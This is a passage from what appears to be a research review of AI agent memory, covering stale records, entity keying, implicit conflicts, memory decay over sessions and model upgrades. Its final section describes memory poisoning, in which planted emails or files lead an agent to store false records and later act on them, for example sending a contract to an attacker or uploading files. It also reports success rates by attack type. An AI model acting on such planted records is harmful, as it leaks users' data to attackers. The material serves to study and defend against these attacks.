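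On a list of 455 statements, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though that text always included the current statement. On questions about statements that also had an obsolete version, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%.

These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of staleness alone, because the benchmark's updates are invented and the old values are often true in the real world. In one list, the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* is first Pierre Beaumarchais and later Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training as well as on the old record. This is less of a concern for StaleBench, where, without any records, Qwen2.5-14B answered only 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%.

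### Deciding whether two statements concern the same fact

Before a system can remove an old version, it must recognise that a new statement concerns a fact already in the store. Murshed calls this step keying. It is harder in conversation, where people introduce "Marcelo Ebrard" once and then say "Ebrard", than in text that repeats the full name in every sentence. The table shows how often the current version came first with different keying methods, all of which overwrite the old record.

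| Method of keying | Full names throughout | Short forms after the first mention |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.6 decides | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Shared three-letter fragments | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of names and known aliases | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Three-letter fragments, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
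| Names and aliases, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Perfect keying | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Even with perfect keying, the result fell to 82.7%, because the system still searched by similarity and a question about "Marcelo Ebrard" could miss a record that referred to him only as "Ebrard". Identifying the person in the question as well as in the records avoids many of those misses. This takes no extra model calls, and Murshed knows of no memory system that does it.

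The language model rarely confused two different facts. More often, it failed to link versions of the same fact, and with short forms it split 52.4% of facts across several records. The four candidates it was given included the right one in 86% of cases, so the model's choices caused errors more often than the search did. However, most of the methods that outperformed it used a list of names, which it didn't have.

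Those lists were also unrealistically good, since they contained exactly the people the test asked about. Increasing the number of names from 468 to 2,995 widened the gap between the method based on three-letter fragments and perfect keying from 11.3 points to 28.6. Letter fragments also can't connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, but an alias list can. An assistant for one company could maintain an alias list of the company's staff, servers and projects, but a general-purpose assistant would encounter new names every day.

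When the system matched full names exactly, marking old records invalid was as accurate as overwriting them but left about twice as many records in storage (995 against 467). When it used the unreliable similarity threshold, marking records invalid was slightly less accurate than overwriting them (82.1% against 85.9%), because correct records that the system had wrongly marked invalid ranked below the ones that displaced them.

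Each of these remedies depends on some signal about time. Date reranking uses timestamps, and scrambling them cut its rate of correct first results from 92.5% to 48.4%. Plain overwriting keeps whatever arrived last. Bad timestamps did not affect it, but scrambling the order of arrival cut its rate from 97.2% to 47.2%. Records can arrive out of order in practice, for example when a colleague forwards last month's email about a server that has since moved. The system then replaces the right address with the old one, and because only one version is left, the reader sees no contradiction. Overwriting only when the incoming record has a later date prevents this if the dates are right.

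### How four memory systems coped

Murshed also ran Mem0, Graphiti, LangMem and his own reconstruction of ERASE on 150 of the facts. Qwen2.5-14B answered the questions from the five records each system returned, without dates. The model in brackets decided what to store.

| System | Current value in first result | Old and new in top five | Answers correct | Answers correct with short forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
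| Cosine similarity, keeps everything | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0 0.1.118, updates records (Qwen2.5-14B) | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11, only adds records (Qwen2.5-14B) | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search (Qwen2.5-14B) | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first (Qwen2.5-14B) | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem (Qwen2.5-14B) | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
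| LangMem (GLM-4.6) | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE (Qwen2.5-14B) | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE (GLM-4.6) | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The systems failed at different steps. Graphiti invalidated records 157 times for 179 changes, but its default search ignored the invalidations. Making the search use them raised the reader's accuracy by 30 points. In the older version of Mem0, the smaller model often marked a record as updated without changing its text.

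LangMem did worse with the larger model, GLM-4.6, which merged separate statements into career histories listing every team a person had been with. It sometimes added events from its training that no statement had mentioned. The reader then had to work out from the history which team was current. ERASE did best, but with the smaller model it deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't concern. For 13.3% of the facts, no version remained among the results.

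Results from 150 facts and one reader are too little evidence to rank the products, but memory systems have also struggled with changing facts in other tests. *MemConflict*, a benchmark of contradictory memories, includes questions about facts that change over time. *EMIR²* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that Mem0 answered 12.2% of these correctly, A-MEM 36.0%, Letta 39.6% and LangMem 49.7%. *EvalMem* (2026) found that seven memory systems all scored lower on a benchmark of changing states than on LoCoMo, by 7.3 points on average. They did worst on rollbacks, with 47.3% correct. In a rollback, a state returns to an earlier value, which a system may have overwritten.

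### Changes that nobody announces

A user who says "I no longer cycle to work" creates an explicit conflict with an earlier record, but people often reveal such changes indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant that he enjoys riding a bike to work every day. Months later he says that he broke his leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. He doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant shouldn't suggest a bike route that week. The paper calls this an implicit conflict, because the new statement invalidates an old record without referring to it.

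Implicit conflicts can be direct or propagated. In a direct conflict, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lived in Seattle and is now setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland has probably moved. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines another, as the broken leg undermines the cycling commute. Keying can't catch propagated conflicts, because it correctly files the leg and the commute as different facts.

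The STALE benchmark contains 400 scenarios, in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three probes. For the cyclist, they are:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still commutes by bike;
- a request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an ordinary request that mentions neither the bike nor the injury, such as a commute plan for the week.

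| Conflict and probe | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o mini | LightMem, with GPT-4o mini | CUPMEM, with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: question | 92.0% | 76.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
| Direct: false premise | 30.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 78.0% |
| Direct: ordinary request | 71.0% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Propagated: question | 69.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 21.5% | 89.0% |
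| Propagated: false premise | 14.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 75.0% |
| Propagated: ordinary request | 55.0% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 31.3% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 17.8% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best among the existing models and memory systems. It recognised 92% of direct conflicts when asked about them, but accepted the outdated premise in most requests that contained one. Mem0 and Zep, both running on GPT-4o mini, scored 8.3% and 6.0% overall, no better than GPT-4o mini alone.

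The memory system LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the ordinary requests, but 78.6% of the answers based on that evidence still failed. This was partly because the system rarely updated old records. When new evidence arrived, it found the matching old record in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those records as needing an update. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap for conflicts that have no settled answer. Models often described the conflict correctly but failed to ask the question that would have changed their recommendation.

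Some of STALE's scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the benchmark takes this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland. A careful assistant might ask whether the user is travelling. The language model that graded the answers agreed with people 95.8% of the time, but this doesn't show that each scenario's conclusion is the only reasonable one.

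CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, handles implicit conflicts when new information arrives. A language model extracts changes in the user's situation and looks for old records they might affect, including those about other areas of life. After a house move, for instance, it checks the records about commuting. For each old record, it either keeps it, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown. When answering a question, the system may rely only on records still active, and it blocks premises it has already found outdated.

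CUPMEM, which marks outdated records as stale, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from rejecting false premises. On ordinary requests it scored 32% and 43%, compared with Gemini's 71% and 55%, so marking a record stale does not ensure that a weak model plans well around the change.

In September 2026, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested other models in *TRACE*, adapting STALE's propagated conflicts to an agent that rejoins a team after its colleagues have changed the plans. With an unchanged memory policy, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22.1%. TRACE, which checks each old record against the changes when the agent returns, raised these scores to 88.8% and 54.4%. The adapted task differs too much from the original to compare these scores with the 55.2%, but the wide gap between the two models suggests that performance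 on these conflicts depends heavily on the model. Neither set of results covers the strongest models of late 2026.

The checks use many more tokens. On a subset with Qwen3.5-122B, the unchanged policy scored 33.3% using about 0.2 million tokens per episode, TRACE scored 58.9% using about 0.5 million, and CUPMEM scored 80.6% using about 2 million. On another benchmark, where the changes were explicit in the updates, TRACE produced no consistent gain.

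### Following the links between records

CUPMEM has to infer which old records a change might affect. If the agent had noted what each record was based on, a program could find the affected records by following those links. Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when a reason no longer held. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agent memory in *PACMI*.

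Suppose a store holds the record "The user lives in Sydney". It supports a second record, "The user can take the ferry to work", which the agent used when it decided to recommend a ferry pass. The user then moves to San Francisco. A language model compares this news with the old records and identifies the Sydney record as replaced, and PACMI marks it "superseded". PACMI then follows the "supports" link and marks the ferry claim "needs verification", since San Francisco has ferries too. It also follows the "used by" link and marks the recommendation "historical only". A record that the user likes boats stays "active" because it has no link to the Sydney record, however similar its wording. For questions about the present, the search favours active records, and a further model call checks whether the question assumes something outdated.

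Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with three questions each, about the present, about the past and with a stale premise.

| Method | Present | Stale premise | Past | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Model rewrites old records | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Simplified CUPMEM | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Simplified A-MEM | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
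| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The results are weak evidence for following links. Without it, errors rose only from 3 to 11 in 300 answers, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.057). Removing the premise check lowered overall accuracy to 83%. Each case had only six old records and the reader received five, so it could usually work out the consequences without links. Links might matter more in a store of thousands of records, where the reader would never see most of the affected ones.

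The benchmark also supplied the links, which people or models would have to create in a real store. An agent could record them with little extra work as it writes, by noting which records it had just read, but reconstructing them later from the text would be much harder. PACMI made 400 extra model calls over the test, four times as many as the other methods that update their records, and most of those calls were to check premises.

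The case for keeping old records is stronger. The method that rewrote them answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past, because it had not kept the earlier values. A developer who wants to know which server received a build in April needs the address that was right in April. Old records also help an auditor see why an agent acted as it did.

### Leaving the conflict to the reader

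Much of the machinery for handling outdated records may be unnecessary if a capable model can see the dates. In StaleBench, showing the year raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 32.7% to 98.3% with all the old versions still in the store. This adds only a few tokens per record.

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, studied why a model that has version numbers still picks an old value. On MemoryAgentBench's longest list, GPT-4o mini answered 61% of single-step questions correctly when it answered directly from ten retrieved statements. When it first listed the statements that matched the question and then chose the newest, it answered 82% correctly. Having ordinary code choose the newest also gave 82%. The model could compare version numbers once it had a list of matching statements, but it had trouble finding and comparing them in one step. GPT-4o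 reached 93% with the same listing step and code choosing the newest. The method didn't help with real chat histories from another benchmark, where it answered 26 of 45 questions about updated facts correctly, compared with 29 for direct answering.

Some low scores on MemoryAgentBench also come from official answers that break the benchmark's own rule, "the newest statement wins". In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that applies this rule without a language model. It answered 80% of the 800 questions correctly, but for 67 others, the official answer follows only from statements that later ones had replaced. For example, one list says that the capital of India is New Delhi and later that it is Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90% of the single-step questions right and only 10% of those 67, most of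 which need several steps. The problem doesn't affect the main experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues, since the program answered every single-step question on that list correctly.

A record's date helps only if it shows when the fact was known to be true, rather than when the record was written. A summary that an agent writes today may repeat an address from March but carry today's date. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested a related case with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A calendar entry in the prompt gave the correct meeting room, and a stale note gave another. The largest model ignored the plain note every time, but followed it every time when the note was made to look newer and more credible. Across all variations, a newer date made the largest model 56 percentage points more likely to follow the stale note, compared with 26 points for the smallest.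 The larger models were better at using dates, so a misleading date affected them more. Resolving the conflict before the model saw it gave nearly perfect accuracy at every size. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might give the calendar more weight, but it still could not tell from a date alone that the date was wrong.

Sometimes two records conflict and neither is known to be newer. *MoM* (2026) tested pairs of reports that put the same object in different places, with no sign of which was more recent or reliable. A store that keeps the last report is right half the time by chance. Graphiti usually chose between the reports when they arrived, leaving both valid in only 10.7% of cases. After later evidence showed which report was right, it answered 39.3% of questions correctly. A store that recorded the conflict as open and resolved it when that evidence arrived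 answered 97.9% correctly.

Implicit conflicts are the hardest case for this approach. The models tested in STALE received the conversations in chronological order, so they could tell which statement was newer, and most still failed. The date on the message about the broken leg doesn't show that the injury affects a commute, and a search for "commute" may never return the message. Reliable dates and a capable reader may be enough for facts with one clear current value, such as a server address. When a change affects other parts of a user's life, the agent has a better chance of catching the conflict when the news arrives than later, though this can use a lot of tokens, as it did in CUPMEM.

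## Losing and confusing facts as the store grows

An assistant can become less reliable over months even if every record in its store came from an honest source and is still true. Suppose a user mentions their library membership number in the first week, then mentions their uncle's and their cousin's over the following months. When the user asks for their own number, the assistant may no longer have it, or may give the uncle's instead.

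Zhu and colleagues call this decline "aging", and the library numbers come from AgingBench, the benchmark they built to measure it. They distinguish four causes and give each its own measure:

- Compression loss happens when a system drops a fact while writing or rewriting its notes. It has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask. The measure is the share of facts missing from memory at the end.
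- Interference happens when a fact is still in memory, but similar records crowd it out of the search results or the model mistakes one of them for it. The measure is the drop in accuracy on facts that are still there.
- Failure to revise is the problem of stale records. The measure is the share of changed values for which the agent gives an old version.
- Maintenance damage happens when an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that writes its memory, removes facts it already had. The measure is the extra share of facts lost compared with a run without the operation.

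### Ten memory systems over 50 sessions

AgingBench has six scenarios, including a researcher's assistant, a programmer's assistant and one for travel, shopping and email. A program inserts facts into ordinary conversations, so the correct answers are known in advance. In the main experiments, each history has 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. The user states each lasting fact once, in the first eight sessions, and later mentions a dozen similar facts about other people. Other values, such as the user's current coworking space, change about 24 times. The agent answers questions at ten checkpoints, and a program compares each name or number with the answer key. Further experiments use histories of 200 sessions and about 444,000 tokens.

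The questions are answerable. GPT-6-sol, a strong model, got 99% of them right when it read the whole history.

The table shows the four losses between session 8 and session 50. GPT-6-luna wrote the memory and answered the questions. In the last column, GPT-4o mini took over writing the memory at session 30.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Facts lost | Accuracy lost on stored facts | Old version given | Extra facts lost after model change |
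|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Every message, with embedding search | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| HippoRAG 2 | Every message, plus a graph of statements | 0% | 27 points | 59% | 0 points |
| A-MEM | A linked note for each message | 0% | 36 points | 74% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS | Messages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| LightMem | Extracted facts | 1% | 23 points | 52% | 0 points |
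| SimpleMem | Extracted facts, with planned searches | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts that a model adds, changes or deletes | 8% | 18 points | 35% | 1 point |
| Notebook | Notes that the model edits after each session | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summary | One text that the model rewrites after each session | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Summary plus latest session | A summary of older sessions and the full text of the latest | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

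Plain retrieval lost no facts because it kept every message, but it became much worse at finding the right one. The summary plus latest session rarely gave an outdated value, but it lost nearly every fact that had never changed. The changing values came up about every other session, so a recent one was usually available, whereas the user had mentioned the library number only once.

Some of the low numbers make a system look better than it is. An agent that has completely forgotten a value can't answer with an old version of it, and a memory that has already lost 97% of its facts has few left to lose when a new model takes over.

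A main finding of Zhu and colleagues is that no system had the lowest loss on all four measures. But a system can still do well on all four. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the model, neither the notebook nor SimpleMem lost more than 6% on any measure. Both were more expensive than plain retrieval. With GPT-6-luna, 18 histories cost at least $8.50 with SimpleMem and $3.30 with the notebook, compared with $1.30 for plain retrieval. Results also varied widely between histories, often by 15 to 20 points, so gaps of a few points between systems mean little.

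### How rewriting loses a fact

Zhu and colleagues tracked one fact through the summary kept by GPT-6-luna. In session 4 the user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence. The summary could be at most 2% as long as the history. The line about the brand was 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 and 93% of the way through by session 30, because the model kept adding text above it. In each of the next five sessions the model exceeded the limit, even on a second attempt, and the program cut 159 to 630 words from the end. By session 35 these cuts had removed the brand, although the model had never judged it unimportant.

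A notebook kept by GPT-4o mini lost the same fact in a different way. The model recorded VelvetEssence as the user's preferred "store", so when the question asked for a cosmetics brand, the agent named one that a neighbour liked. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. A program could block such an update by limiting how many notes the model may delete at once.

Frequent rewriting gives an agent more chances to lose or confuse facts. *MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on long histories of repeated changes, such as successive versions of Wikipedia articles. In one experiment, a memory agent received its input in larger pieces, so it updated its memory fewer times. Accuracy generally rose, especially on questions about earlier states. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that revising lessons after every puzzle makes them worse.

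Zhang and colleagues also let stronger models manage their own notes over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the 50 test puzzles without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still a net gain. The declines from the peak are six puzzles for GPT-5.5 and five for Claude Sonnet 5, and measuring from the best checkpoint exaggerates them. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11 puzzles, which is harder to attribute to chance.

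### How similar records crowd out the right one

A search by meaning returns a limited number of records, and every new record on a similar topic competes for those places. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, express this as a formula. Let μ be the probability that a new record lands close enough to an old one to compete with it, and n the number of records added since. The chance that the old record is still retrievable is then

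R = e^(−μn)

Suppose one new record in a thousand competes with the library number. After 500 new records, the chance of finding the number is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. After 2,000, it is about 14%. The formula assumes that a single competitor can displace a record. A search that returns ten records can still find the right one when several others compete with it, so its decline starts later. By this argument, some interference is unavoidable in this kind of search as the store keeps growing, but we can't tell from it how much a particular store will have.

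Keyword search showed no such forgetting in the tests, but it agreed with embedding search on only 15.5% of queries, so it lost most of the ability to search by meaning. It would also help little with the library numbers, because "my uncle's library membership number" contains nearly all the same words.

In AgingBench, interference was hard to notice from the answers. With plain retrieval and GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the lasting facts fell from 95% at session 8 to 58% at session 50, but the agent rarely said it didn't know. It increasingly gave a value belonging to somebody else. The prompt contributed by asking for only a name or number, which discourages a model from admitting uncertainty. But the search results would mislead a more cautious model too, since they contain a plausible answer. Regularly asking the agent questions whose answers it should still know is a more reliable check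 than watching for refusals or error messages.

### Finding the stage that failed

Zhu and colleagues test whether writing, searching or reading caused a wrong answer by replacing one part of the system at a time with a perfect substitute and asking the same questions again.

- P1 is the agent's accuracy with its own store and its own search.
- P2 is its accuracy when a program fetches the relevant records from the agent's own store.
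- P3 is its accuracy when the program supplies the relevant messages from the original history.

The substitutes also supply the competing facts, such as the uncle's number, without marking which is which. The errors are the differences:

read error = P2 − P1

write error = P3 − P2

use error = 1 − P3

Suppose the three accuracies are 50%, 70% and 95%. The read error is then 20 points, the write error 25 and the use error 5, which add up to the 50% of questions the agent got wrong. Perfect search would raise its accuracy to 70%. Perfect writing might add less than 25 points, because the agent's own search could miss some of the newly stored facts. A question that would fail at both the write and read stages counts as a write error.

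Summaries and notebooks go into the prompt whole, so there is no search to replace. For these, the researchers check whether the text contains the correct value. They count a missing value as a write error and a value that was present but that the model overlooked as a read error.

In one case, the user had said that their budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Much later they mentioned that CoinWatch, an app belonging to someone called Alex, works with StarlingBank. When the user asked which bank their own app worked with, six of seven systems answered "StarlingBank", for different reasons:

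- Plain retrieval had found the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" but not the one before it, which said what "it" was. Fetching both fixed the answer, so the search was at fault. LightMem and MemoryOS also recovered with a perfect search.
- Mem0 had stored the same sentence without its subject, and no record connected ZephyrBank with PennyTrack. Only the original messages fixed the answer, so the writing was at fault.
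- The two summaries no longer contained ZephyrBank at all, which was also a failure of writing.

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) used the same kind of substitution on 48 generated histories, with two models of seven and eight billion parameters. When the memory consisted of notes written by a model, 80% of the lost accuracy came from writing the notes, while 81% came from retrieval when the agent searched the original text instead. Their search was deliberately simple, so a better one would probably reduce retrieval's share.

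The use error is easy to underestimate because the substitutes contain only the relevant messages. For Mem0 at session 50, it was 2% with those messages alone and 20% when they were mixed with the agent's search results.

### What a stronger model repairs

A better model helps only with the stages it carries out. The table shows accuracy on the lasting facts at session 50.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
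|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Plain retrieval | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Notebook | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Summary plus latest session | 7% | 2% | 8% |

With plain retrieval, using a better model brought only a small gain. A better model may write better queries, but the index determines which messages come back, and the model can't use a message it never receives. With the notebook, the model also decides what to write down, and the gain was far larger. The summary did badly with all three models because of its tight word limit.

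The first row also shows that newer models could have managed at this length without a memory system. But reading 122,000 tokens for every question is expensive, and some questions remain hard even when the model reads the whole history. In the 200-session histories, GPT-6-luna read everything and had to count the different values an attribute had taken so far. It was right 92% of the time when there were six values and 6% when there were 30. A counter that ordinary code updates at each change would avoid this problem.

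*MINTEval* reports a similar contrast. Replacing Qwen3.6-35B with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved results by 55.7% when the model received the full history, but by only 1.7% on average when it used a retrieval or memory system. Part of the larger gain may come from different context limits, since the researchers allowed Qwen 65,000 tokens and Gemini a million, while the histories averaged about 139,000.

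### Direct questions and real tasks

A user is more likely to ask an agent for an email to their nutritionist about next month's meal plan than to ask "Who is my current nutritionist?", which specifies exactly what the agent has to look up. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote their direct questions as requests like the one for an email, accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested. Unclear wording didn't cause most of the drop, because they had kept only requests that a model could complete when given the relevant messages.

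Systems that search their memory did worse because the agent first had to work out that it needed a name, and its vaguer queries returned more of the competing records. Systems that keep their memory in the prompt often still had the name but overlooked it while writing the email. Most of the failed replies looked finished but contained a placeholder, left the name out or used someone else's. Only a minority asked the user for the name. Scores on direct questions are therefore closer to an upper limit on how reliable an agent will be at work.

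In other respects AgingBench may be harsher than real use. Its 50-session version contains as much competing material as its 200-session version, including details few users would mention, such as a dozen other people's library numbers. The percentages can't be converted into a monthly rate of decline. Most runs also used small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, and Zhu and colleagues have no measurements from deployed agents. The four causes are likely to occur in deployed agents, but how quickly they build up is unknown.

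### Changing the model behind a store

A store can outlast several models. An upgrade may replace the model that writes to the store, the one that reads from it, or both.

Zhu and colleagues replaced only the model that writes the memory. When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6-luna, the notebook lost 18 points more of its facts than it would have without the switch. The reverse switch reduced the loss by 21 points. But a newer model doesn't always preserve more facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over the summary plus latest session from Haiku 4.5, the memory lost 64 points more of its facts. Systems that search over stored records lost at most 3 points more, presumably because a new model leaves most of the old records alone.

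Goyal and Ray tested what happens when a new model reads a store that another model wrote. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Store | Reader | Store written by the reader | Store written by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Records in a fixed format | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 98.8% | 98.8% |

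Both models did better with Qwen's notes, which had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence in a preliminary check, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. Llama's gain from using Qwen's notes and Qwen's loss from using Llama's nearly cancel out, so averaging them would have hidden the loss. Rewriting Llama's notes in Qwen's style didn't help, which suggests that the problem was missing content and not unfamiliar wording.

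Records in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", survived the change almost perfectly. But Goyal and Ray designed the format around the same kinds of event that generated the histories, so it had a place for every fact they asked about, which won't be true of everything real users mention.

Notes about how to solve problems may transfer less well between models than facts do. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model advice drawn from either its own attempts or those of a 32-billion-parameter model. On a set of mathematics problems, the small model solved 52.2% without advice, 60.0% with its own and 50.6% with the larger model's. On a set of programming problems, it solved 42.7% both without advice and with its own, but 34.1% with the larger model's. The larger model's advice helped slightly on two other sets. Comparing both models' attempts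 at the same problem and storing what separated success from failure worked better, raising the scores on the first two sets to 67.0% and 74.4%. This method requires running both models on problems with known answers, which a user's personal history doesn't provide.

Two models may also read the same record differently. "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off" leaves open whether the client has signed off. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, propose rewriting such records once, when the agent stores them, to make conditions, dates and the user's feelings explicit. They tested this on 176 invented records with models from three families. Agreement between the models on facts barely changed, from 0.730 to 0.735 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on emotional content rose from 0.682 to 0.732, but they made six comparisons, so this could be chance. Even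 a clear increase wouldn't show that the models had understood the user correctly, because an inaccurate rewrite could lead them all to the same mistake.

Keeping the original history makes some damage repairable. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes so that the new model reached at least 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Repairs using only the old notes failed for all 48 histories. With the original text, Qwen succeeded for 34 of them, at a typical cost of $0.76 each, while Llama ran out of output space every time. But the original text contains everything the user said, so keeping it creates privacy risks and leaves more to delete on request.

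They also tested a quick check to run before an upgrade, in which the new model answers 20 questions from the old store. Its score typically differed by about 10 points from its score on the other 140 questions, so the check can stop a disastrous change but would often miss a five-point loss.

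## Records planted by an attacker

An email assistant reads a message saying that the user's colleague Maria has a new address, and stores the address. A month later the user asks the assistant to send Maria a draft contract, and the assistant sends it to the stranger who wrote the message. Like the wrong records described earlier, this one was false from the start, but an attacker planted it deliberately. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

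Memory poisoning is related to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text, and a model follows them as if they came from the user. An ordinary prompt injection works only while that text is in the context window, so the attacker has to get it in front of the model again to repeat the effect in a later session. With memory poisoning, the attacker only has to get a record into memory once. After that, the agent adds the record to the context whenever its search returns it, perhaps weeks later. Checking the later session for suspicious documents won't help, because the attacker's original message isn't there.

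Early studies gave the attacker more access than most outsiders have. *AgentPoison* (2024) assumed that the attacker could put records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base. In *MINJA* (2025), the attacker could only send the agent requests, as a user would, and get it to store the results. This threat is realistic for an agent that serves many people from one shared store, but less so for a personal assistant. The main 2026 studies assume an outsider who can't open the store, doesn't know what is in it and can't talk to the agent. This attacker can only supply something that the agent will read while working.

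### From a stored record to a harmful action

A planted record does harm only if the agent stores it, later retrieves it, and then acts on it. The overall chance is the product of three rates, each measured among the cases that passed the step before:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved) × P(used)

With invented rates of 90%, 50% and 60%, an attack that gets into the store 90% of the time would change the outcome of a later task 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27).

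That figure is for a single later task, but the record stays in the store. Suppose five relevant tasks follow, each with an independent 30% chance that the agent retrieves the record and acts on it. The chance of at least one harmful action is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 75%. The true figure would be lower because the outcomes aren't independent. A model that doesn't act on a record the first time probably won't act on it later.

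Dash and colleagues used MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to measure separately whether an agent stores planted content and whether that content later influences its responses. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model in both. Each case hides the content in something the agent needs for a task, such as a file or an email. A language model then checks whether the content has entered the store. In a new session, the user makes a related request, and the same language model judges whether the content influenced the response.

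On average, the two agents stored the planted content in 50.5% of cases, and it influenced the later session in 41.1% of the cases where they had stored it. The paper calls these the attack success rate and the retrieval success rate. The names are misleading, because the first counts attacks that didn't change the agent's behaviour, and the second counts only cases where the content influenced the session as well as being retrieved. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack gives the share of all cases in which the agent stored the content and it then influenced the later session.

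| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | Influence if stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Influence if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| A command tied to a routine reply by the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until the agent summarizes | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
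| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| A false report of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| An extra step in a reusable skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The attacks passed every step about 5% of the time with OpenClaw and 43% with Hermes, so the 21% obtained by multiplying the two headline averages doesn't describe either agent. Since both used the same model, the difference must come from the programs around it. Hermes saves information more freely and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. MPBench doesn't measure how much useful information OpenClaw misses as a result.

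Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a planted record lies dormant until a relevant request arrives. They paired ordinary documents with 700 false claims about the user. Of these, 500 were meant to influence what an assistant says, for example by naming a certain brand as the user's favourite. The other 200 were meant to make an agent take an action, such as uploading files to an outside address.

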